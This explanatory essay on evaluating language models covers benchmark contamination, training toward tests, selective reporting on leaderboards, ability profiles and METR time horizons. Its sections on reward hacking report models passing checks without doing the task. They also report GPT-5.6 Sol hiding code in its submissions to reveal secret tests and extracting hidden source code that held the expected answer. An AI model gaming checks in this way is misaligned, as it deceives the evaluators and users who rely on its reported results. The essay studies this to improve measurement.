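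The evidence supports this defence reasonably well. Jo and Wilson found that average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked their models in the same order, although the theories define ability differently. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random would come in the same order on two different tasks about 73% of the time. The figure is about 54% for the least related pair of tasks, which is close to chance, and about 89% for the most closely related pair. However, the models in this data ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights, and models that differ so much are easier to rank than a few leading ones.

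A ranking can therefore support the claim that one model is better than another at problems like those in the test, provided that the gap is clearly larger than the effects of chance and wording. It is also useful for tracking progress on an unchanged test or choosing a shortlist of models. It does not show that the leading model can reason, because the best of ten models may still reason poorly. It also does not show how often that model will be right in a classroom or whether its mistakes will be harmless. These claims depend on absolute performance, which the defence does not cover.

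If a mathematics benchmark and a sarcasm benchmark rank models in nearly the same order, a buyer can use either to find a generally strong model. But the agreement is also evidence that neither benchmark isolates the ability in its name. A headteacher could use the mathematics ranking to pick three models to try. To choose between them, she would do better to give each one fifty pieces of her pupils' homework, with the mistakes left in, and have a mathematics teacher assess the responses.

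## What happens to a score when developers train towards it

A headteacher's homework trial has an advantage over any public benchmark because no developer has seen the homework. Developers build their next model with public benchmarks, or at least the scores, in mind. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But a score can also rise because the model has improved. An investigator can find out whether it has by testing the model on new questions, on a related task and in real use.

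| What raised the score | Fresh test of the same kind | Related task | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general ability improved | The gain remains | Some gain | A gain wherever the work needs that ability |
| The developer trained the model on the kind of task tested | The gain remains | A gain only where the format or method is the same | A gain for people who bring that kind of task |
| Test items entered the training data | Most of the gain disappears | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
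| The developer reported the best of many variants, prompts or scaffolds | The part due to luck disappears | A gain only if the chosen version is better in general | A gain only if users get the chosen version and it suits their work |
| The system exploits the scoring | The gain remains under the same scoring rule and disappears under a sound one | A gain where the scoring has the same loophole | No gain, and perhaps harm |

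### Where 20 points could come from

Suppose a company's old model scores 60% on a public benchmark of 500 school word problems and its new model scores 80%. An investigator writes 5,000 fresh problems of the same kind and difficulty, and gets these invented results:

| Test | Old model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Fresh problems, same scoring program | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
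| The same answers, checked by people | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Fresh problems after identical practice for both models, checked by people | 72% | 75% | 3 points |
| Finding the mistake in a pupil's working | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

Six points of the gain disappear on fresh problems, so that part of the gain is specific to the original 500 questions. Either the new model saw some of those questions in training, or the company picked the variant that happened to do best on them. If the company tried 20 equally good variants, each with a true accuracy of 74%, the highest score would average about 78%. Lucky selection could therefore explain about four of the six points, but probably not all six.

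Another four points come from a scoring program that accepted any list of numbers containing the right one. People checking the answers find 200 in which the new model had listed several numbers. Seven more points disappear once both models have had the same practice. The remaining three points are the most likely to reflect a general improvement, and the small gain on pupils' mistakes is consistent with this.

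A teacher who wants word problems solved would still gain ten points by switching to the new model today. Most of that gain comes from practice, which makes no difference to her but matters to someone who takes the benchmark as evidence that the new model reasons better.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen by accident, because much of that data comes from the web, where people post and discuss benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, there are 50 fairies above a forest, half as many join them, and then 30 fly away. A developer can search the training data for this wording and delete it, but the search would miss a copy that changed the fairies to dragons and rephrased the sentences. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrases get past such filters, and that test material can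 also enter through datasets derived from a benchmark.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The developers compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Only someone who holds the training data can run this check, and it covers only the data compared. Developers who start from a model that another company pretrained may be unable to search the text used to pretrain it.

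Outsiders usually have to rely on new questions to check for contamination. A lower score on these suggests contamination only if they are as easy as the old ones. The questions in *GSM-Symbolic* may have been harder because they used larger numbers.

### The same practice for every model

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that brings knowledge of the test into training. Some developers add questions with answers to the pretraining text. Others, including those of Gemma and Llama 3, choose their mixture of training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. The paper doesn't treat this as cheating. It compares the practice to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at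 the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became common.

Their experiment gave every model the altitude training. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They then estimated the newer models' lead at equal computing power with the equation

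$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the level of $\log C$ at which scores start to rise above guessing, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead. That lead was over 7 percentage points on MMLU and over 19 on GSM8K.

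Next, they trained all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. The average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the gap on purpose. They trained some of the older models on the task material, which gave those models a lead similar to that of the newer models. When they then trained both groups further, the lead disappeared.

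Another of their experiments suggests that contamination is unlikely to be the main cause. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually give a model the question and check which of the four answers it rates as the most probable continuation. In this format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the four answers in the prompt and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared. When they tested MMLU without the listed options, the newer models' lead disappeared. Memorised MMLU questions would not explain why the format mattered on ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

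The equal scores after training are harder to interpret. The older models may have lacked only practice, or the 600,000 mathematics examples may have taught them things that the newer models had already learned from better data. In the second case, the original gap reflected a real difference in mathematical ability. The newer models also had a practical advantage, since Llama 3 with 8 billion weights closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion and is much cheaper to run.

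Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 before this training to 0.76 after it on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks would put a random pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

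This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. However, the models had at most 14 billion weights. The selection of benchmarks also probably favoured the method a little, because Zhang and colleagues dropped six that behaved oddly in training, for instance by failing to improve over a fifth of the models. They say their method measures a model's potential. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents needs that measure, but someone who will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary score.

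The method requires training examples for every task, and many current benchmarks have none. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training examples with one example and reinforcement learning on the remaining test questions. This also made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA more similar.

### The best of many attempts

A developer can also raise a reported score by choosing what to report. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$ and

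$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many private variants and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

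Publishing only the highest rating rewards luck, just as reporting the best of 20 prompts does. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 variants added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a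 simulation, but their figures were inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily.

The noisier the ratings, the more luck contributes. The margins on the two identical copies were about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. Publishing the better of two such copies would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 20 would add about 20. With more votes the margins shrink, and so does the benefit. LMArena is right that the gap between the copies was ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. For companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena promised to mark ratings as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, which removes most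 of the luck.

New votes from the same kind of user cannot correct the score of a variant that is better only at pleasing those users. LMArena doesn't see this as a problem, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But Singh and colleagues have some evidence that the best model for Arena users need not be better elsewhere. They trained three versions of a model with 7 billion weights, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena conversations.

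| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts from LMArena's site, and the win rate is against Llama 3.1 8B. LMArena reasonably objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what human voters would prefer. Both sides have a stake in the dispute: several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own site.

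Developers have the same opportunity when they choose a scaffold. Reiter (2025) repeats a complaint that OpenAI's published score for o1 on SWE-bench Verified was much higher than the one Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself. Reiter thought the change in set-up might be justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Passing the check without doing the task

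Evaluators want to know whether a model did the task, but the scoring program can check only some sign of it, such as a matching number or a passed test. Any output that produces the sign gets credit, even hard-coded answers like those in the example from Cherep and colleagues. Getting credit without doing the task is often called reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* measures it by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks.

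Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse if developers use the same check as the reward. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, one passes by a trick and three pass by a real repair. Training makes both more probable, and the trick may eventually become more common than the repair because it works on more problems. The score rises throughout, and it would rise in the same way on new problems with the same kind of check.

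The investigator therefore has to change the check. She can run extra tests that the agent has never seen, have a programmer read a sample of the repairs, or remove the agent's access to the test files and see whether its score falls. She also has to decide how to count the tricks she finds, as the evaluation organisation METR must in its measurements.

### When aiming at a test works

Developers still have reason to use tests. Researchers in image recognition competed for years on ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which the ranking of models on ImageNet largely carried over to other collections of pictures, even though accuracy often fell.

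Developers can also use test questions to choose ordinary training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares a sample of web documents with over 14,000 benchmark examples and gives the most similar documents the highest scores. A small classifier learns to predict these scores and is then used to score billions of documents. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark example, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 is the closest possible match. The gains from such data therefore need not come from copied questions, though the method is a clear case of training on the test task.

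Developers gain most when they know why a model fails. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) sort test questions into "capability slices" by the information the model gets, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. A slice might contain problems from several benchmarks that all require the model to count under constraints and give a single exact number.

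Li and colleagues at Baidu used this scheme when further pretraining improved a model on 15 of 16 benchmarks but cut its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 47.3% to 25.1%. The score had also collapsed on questions with a short list of possible answers, which gave them reason to doubt that the model had become worse at reasoning, so they read the outputs. On those questions, the extracted answer began with the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% before the extra training. But the model kept writing after that, often starting what looked like a new web page, and the scoring program rejected the result.

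They traced this to the training code, which gave the model no feedback on predicting the marker that ends a document, so it had never learned to stop. When they repeated the training on the same data with only that part changed, the BBH score rose to 66.4%. A developer who trusted the first score might have spent months collecting reasoning problems. Hooker recommended this sort of controlled experiment for research, and here it was used to repair a product.

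In their other case, the model really was weak at mathematics. Li and colleagues identified combinations of operations that it handled badly, such as tracking constraints while checking boundary cases, and chose synthetic training examples that required them. With 128 attempts per problem, the share of AIME problems it solved at least once rose from 6.7% to 26.7% on the 2025 exam and from 0% to 26.7% on the 2026 exam. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the second result is a rise from none to eight. If the same problems both guided the choice of training examples and measured the result, some of the gain may be specific to them, and a later year's exam would be a better test.

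### Keeping the test apart from the training

Li and colleagues found that their model did not stop when it should, and this remained true of that model after they had trained a better one. An evaluation is still a study when developers use its findings to build the next model. But results on the same questions are then weaker evidence about the next model, because the developer has trained it to do well on them, so it needs a new test.

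Hidden questions help, but they become less useful if the developer keeps getting scores back. Suppose a company tests 100 equally good variants on 500 hidden problems, and each variant has a true accuracy of 70%. The highest score will be about 75% on average, even though nobody at the company has seen the problems. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden test as a separate route of contamination. The owner of the test can limit the number of attempts, return only rough scores, or save one set of problems for a single final measurement.

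A test whose scores are no longer informative needs replacing, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-bench Verified. The owner can then publish the old questions so that others can check them for faults. But a model tested only on the old questions is hard to compare with one tested only on the new. Chatbot Arena always has this problem because its users keep changing what they ask. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two types of task, withdrawing one model halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final ranking. Even with this constant change, some questions are repeated. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

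An independent tester has less reason to choose a flattering variant or scaffold. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap how many private variants a company may test at once, for example at three. But outsiders have to trust a tester who keeps the questions secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of such private evaluation, in which an organisation such as Scale AI hides some or all of the process. Engineers could read the tasks in SWE-bench, so they found the broken ones, but a private benchmark with just as many faults could be used to rank models for years. One compromise is to let a few outside reviewers inspect the hidden questions if they promise to keep them secret.

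### Whether to publish hard tests

Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI also object to publishing good tests because they expect developers to use them to build more capable models sooner. Benchmarks attract researchers and money, and developers can use the questions to help choose training data.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should improve safety relative to capabilities and avoid work that advances general capabilities as a side effect. By that standard, a hard public test of general problem-solving looks like a bad project for a safety researcher, since it gives every developer a target and may reveal little about safety. Hendrycks had led the work on MMLU two years earlier, and it became one of the most popular targets.

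Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, disagreed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He accepted that publishing tasks, evaluation methods and results for language-model agents might increase investment in such agents, but thought it would still significantly reduce the risk, because people prepare better when they understand what current systems can do. He also thought that holding back progress on agents now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, when the underlying models are stronger.

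The experiments on training towards tests partly support both sides. Public examples can help developers choose better data, so the worry about publishing tests is reasonable. But much of the lead that newer models had on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared once all the models had equal practice, which suggests that a public test may raise scores faster than it improves general ability. Large companies can also pay for their own private tests, so withholding a public one may slow them very little while leaving regulators and academics with less evidence. Nobody has measured the net effect, which would be hard to do without knowing what developers would have built if the test had not existed.

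Problems with automatic scoring are the easiest to use for training, because a developer can turn the score directly into a reward. A written account of where a model fails is harder to use for training and may be just as informative to a regulator. An evaluator who worries about speeding up development can publish the account, the method and a few sample problems, and keep the remaining problems to test the next model.

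## Profiles that predict where a model will succeed and fail

An account of a model's failures is most useful when it also covers tasks that nobody has given the model yet. The owner of LOOK-UP's table had such an account because she knew in advance which times the program could handle. A similar account of a language model would let a person estimate how likely the model is to get a new question right, and preferably why. Such an account is a behaviour in the formal sense, since it predicts one feature of the output (whether it is correct) from the input.

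An average score doesn't show which questions a model is likely to get right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, and someone who knows only this figure has to give it the same 79.8% chance of solving the easiest problem and the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each question by how much it demands of various abilities, and rate each model on the same scales by how much demand it can meet.

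### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, one for each scale:

| Group | Number of scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | 11 | Logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, modelling other people's minds |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, social sciences, everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | Atypicality (how unusual the question is), volume (how long it takes a person) |

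Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three sample questions per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and a graduate degree. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The same rule applies to the other scales, so that a 4 in logic would be comparable with a 4 in chemistry. A syllogism about five groups of things might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

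Atypicality and volume are included because a question can be hard without demanding much thought. For example, ten simple sums marked as one question give a model more chances to make a mistake than a single sum. A separate percentage measures how difficult it is to guess the answer, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings. This is good, but on a six-level scale, many of GPT-4o's ratings could still differ from the human ratings by one level.

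### Reading an ability from a curve

The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 models, including OpenAI's o1, several Llama models and small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of correct answers at each level of demand and fitted a logistic curve. In its simplest form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(a-d)}},$$

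where $d$ is the demand of the question, $a$ is the model's ability and $k$ is the slope. A model with an ability of 3 and a slope of 1.5 has these chances:

| Demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% | 5% |

A model with an ability of 3 therefore has an even chance of answering a level 3 question correctly, and may still fail some easier ones. A steeper curve would make the model more predictable, because its chance of success would be near 50% on fewer questions.

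The formula is nearly the same as in item response theory, but a question's difficulty comes from the rubric rather than from how other models did on it. One model's results are therefore enough to estimate its abilities, and those estimates don't change when a new model appears. The factors in latent-factor models, by contrast, can change with the collection of language models.

A wrong answer to a question that demands level-5 chemistry and level-2 logic shows little about a model's logic. So to measure an ability at a given level, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left about 3,800 questions. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of them right, and the curve of its success rate at each level gave an ability of 4.3. If someone repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the model's average score would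 fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

Estimates of the highest ability levels are less reliable. The battery has few questions above level 5, so the researchers added an artificial point to every curve, assuming that a model always fails questions at level 20. That point carries half the weight in the fit, and ability estimates above 5 depend heavily on it.

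### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose a test has 50 questions that demand only level-3 knowledge and 50 that demand only level-3 reasoning. Three imaginary models take it, all with a slope of 1.5:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 4 | 2 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Logician | 2 | 4 | 18% | 82% | 50% |
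| All-rounder | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three models would tie on a leaderboard, but their profiles show that they suit different uses. Librarian is the best choice for a publisher who wants facts checked, but a very poor one for someone who wants an argument checked. If a question demands both abilities at level 3, and the chances of meeting each demand multiply, All-rounder succeeds 25% of the time and each of the others about 15%. The profile also shows why a model fails. Librarian fails these questions mostly because its reasoning is weak, so giving it an encyclopedia would hardly help.

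Real profiles differ in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. The reasoning models did better at logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, even with only 7 billion weights. The evidence on modelling other minds is weaker because the battery contains only about 300 suitable questions on it.

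The ratings also show which abilities the benchmarks require. A benchmark based on a civil service examination is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it for lack of knowledge. TimeQA and two other benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one.

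Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a later version of the work, in which some Microsoft researchers took part. It reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the tests demand different levels of ability. This fits the curve for an ability of 3, where the chance of success is 95% at level 1 and 5% at level 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which dates the publication in *Nature* to 1 April 2026, says that the study resolves the debate about whether AI can reason. The study resolves the part of the debate that came from comparing easy tests with hard ones. But some critics doubt that models use reasoning even to reach their correct answers, and a curve that shows only how often models answer correctly can't settle that.

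### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

To test whether the ratings predict performance, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, for each model. It used a question's 18 ratings and the percentage for guessing to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained another random forest on numerical summaries of the words in the question, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make the prediction from the full text.

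They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average success rate for every question. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Summaries of the words |
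|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor using ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama, though it took four seconds per model to train instead of 300 hours. Its advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. The predictor using word summaries was no better than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which words appeared in the hard questions on the old benchmarks. The success rates predicted from ratings also stayed fairly close to the actual rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

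The decline on new benchmarks matters most for strong models. The AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Suppose a company can check only a fifth of o1's answers and picks those with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the company would catch about 60% of the mistakes on familiar tasks and about 40% on a new benchmark. Random checks would catch 20%, so the predictor is clearly worth using, but it would still miss most of the mistakes on new tasks, where the company knows least about o1's performance.

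Microsoft reports that the later version predicts whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. Accuracy is a different measure from AUROC and is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the 2025 questions, always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for o1.

These forecasts also come from a trained predictor, which Zhou and colleagues recommend because it forecasts better than comparing the ability profile directly with a question's demands. A reader can understand an explanation such as "the model has a logical reasoning level of 4", but she can't easily follow the forest of decision trees that makes the best predictions.

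In *Scales++*, another group (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to choose a small but varied sample of benchmark questions, then estimated a model's full score from its answers to that sample. With 0.25% of the questions on a large public leaderboard, their estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. Estimating a full score is easier than predicting single answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The result still shows that the ratings are useful outside the project that produced them.

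### Triangulating one system

The curves treat each ability separately. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) estimate several abilities together from one system's pattern of successes and failures. They studied agents that look for a reward in a simulated world. If an agent fails to find a reward behind a wall, it may have forgotten where the reward was, lost its way, or lacked object permanence (behaving as if hidden things still exist). Its results on other tasks help distinguish between these explanations.

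Suppose an agent has exactly one of these three weaknesses, and each is equally likely beforehand. It succeeds on 10% of the tasks that involve its weakness and 90% of those that don't. It fails to find the hidden reward, which requires all three abilities, but passes a task that tests only memory and another that tests only navigation. The probability of this pattern is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

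if the weakness is object permanence, and

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$$

for each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent lacks object permanence rises from one third to $0.729 / (0.729 + 0.081 + 0.081)$, or about 82%. The calculation needs no results from any other agent.

The real method measures degrees of ability and uses many more tasks. The researchers first draw up a "measurement layout", a diagram of which task features demand which abilities and how these combine. For example, an agent that can't see gains nothing from navigating well, so the layout multiplies the chances of success at each. A program then estimates each ability from the results, with a margin of uncertainty.

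Burden and colleagues applied a simple layout to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics competition. For one agent with 54% overall success, the layout estimated a navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3, give or take 1.08, so the estimate was still very uncertain after 69 tasks. Even so, for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layout predicted results on held-out tasks better than the overall success rate did.

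To test whether the inferred abilities were correct, the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other had to describe them from their results alone. The descriptions were right in about 75% of cases, and were particularly accurate for agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness. The second team failed to identify the "fraudsters", which had no object permanence but went to wherever they had last seen the reward. The method also failed for an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the layout did not include the type of task.

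These mistakes show how much depends on the person who draws the layout, who has to know which shortcuts are possible and include tasks that defeat them. An evaluator choosing perturbations has to do the same. Zhou and colleagues avoid this work by using the same scales for everything, but their curves then ignore how abilities combine. Burden and colleagues suggest that their method would extend to language, but they tested it only on agents in a simulated world.

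### One scale of human working time

METR instead puts all its tasks on a single scale, the time they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model with tools on each task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate.

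The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It corresponds to an ability level, with human time as the only demand. If every doubling of a task's length halved the odds of success, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. METR finds that when models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

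A single scale makes it easy to compare models and follow progress over years, but it leaves out most of what determines success on a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, its chance of success would have been close to 50% on each of these tasks, and in six runs it would have got the same result every time on only about 3% of them, instead of two thirds. Something other than length, such as the knowledge or kind of reasoning a task requires, must explain why GPT-5 succeeded consistently on some of these tasks and failed consistently on others.

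Differences between fields are larger still. METR calls models' abilities uneven, or "jagged", compared with people's, and expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its own tasks are also tidier than most work, with full instructions and an automatic check, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new contractor rather than someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

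#### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the single number isn't even stable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before publishing its findings in June, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

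| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The treatment of cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. For example, if a model makes ten attempts at long tasks and succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure and 70% when it counts as success. Discarding the four attempts with cheating leaves three successes in six, or 50%. Long tasks determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%, and METR has few of them. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Discarding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated left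 no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest of the three values roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three robust, and any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the published report, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

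Counting cheating as failure estimates how often a user will get the work she asked for. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating is close to Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which considers only attempts directed at the task. Both have the drawback that the remaining attempts may not be representative. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting credit, which is a poor measure of programming ability but useful to anyone who relies on automatic checks.

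A profile could report how well GPT-5.6 Sol programs separately from how often it cheats when it can. METR thinks the cheating rate depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so it would need its own test conditions. Researchers have begun to add such tendencies to profiles. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preprint in which measures of tendencies slightly improved predictions of success. Some of the preprint's authors also contribute to the newsletter.

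### Can people predict a model's mistakes?

Most users have no profile and rely on their own impression of a model. This is risky because a model's abilities are uneven, and it may fail easy questions even if it can answer hard ones. A few hard questions are enough to judge a job applicant reasonably well, because a person who can solve a university-level integral can also add fractions.

In 2024, Zhou and several of the same colleagues studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions that ranged from easy to hard for people. The models did better on the easier questions, but not reliably enough for a user to simply trust them at any level of difficulty. The larger models with more training in following instructions avoided fewer questions and more often gave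 a plausible wrong answer instead. When people checked the answers, they often overlooked the mistakes.

In the same year, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model did on one question and judging how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not always match their predictions. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had led them to trust it on questions it got wrong.

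Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge an answer they have already seen. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations reflected the model's own uncertainty, people judged the answers more accurately.

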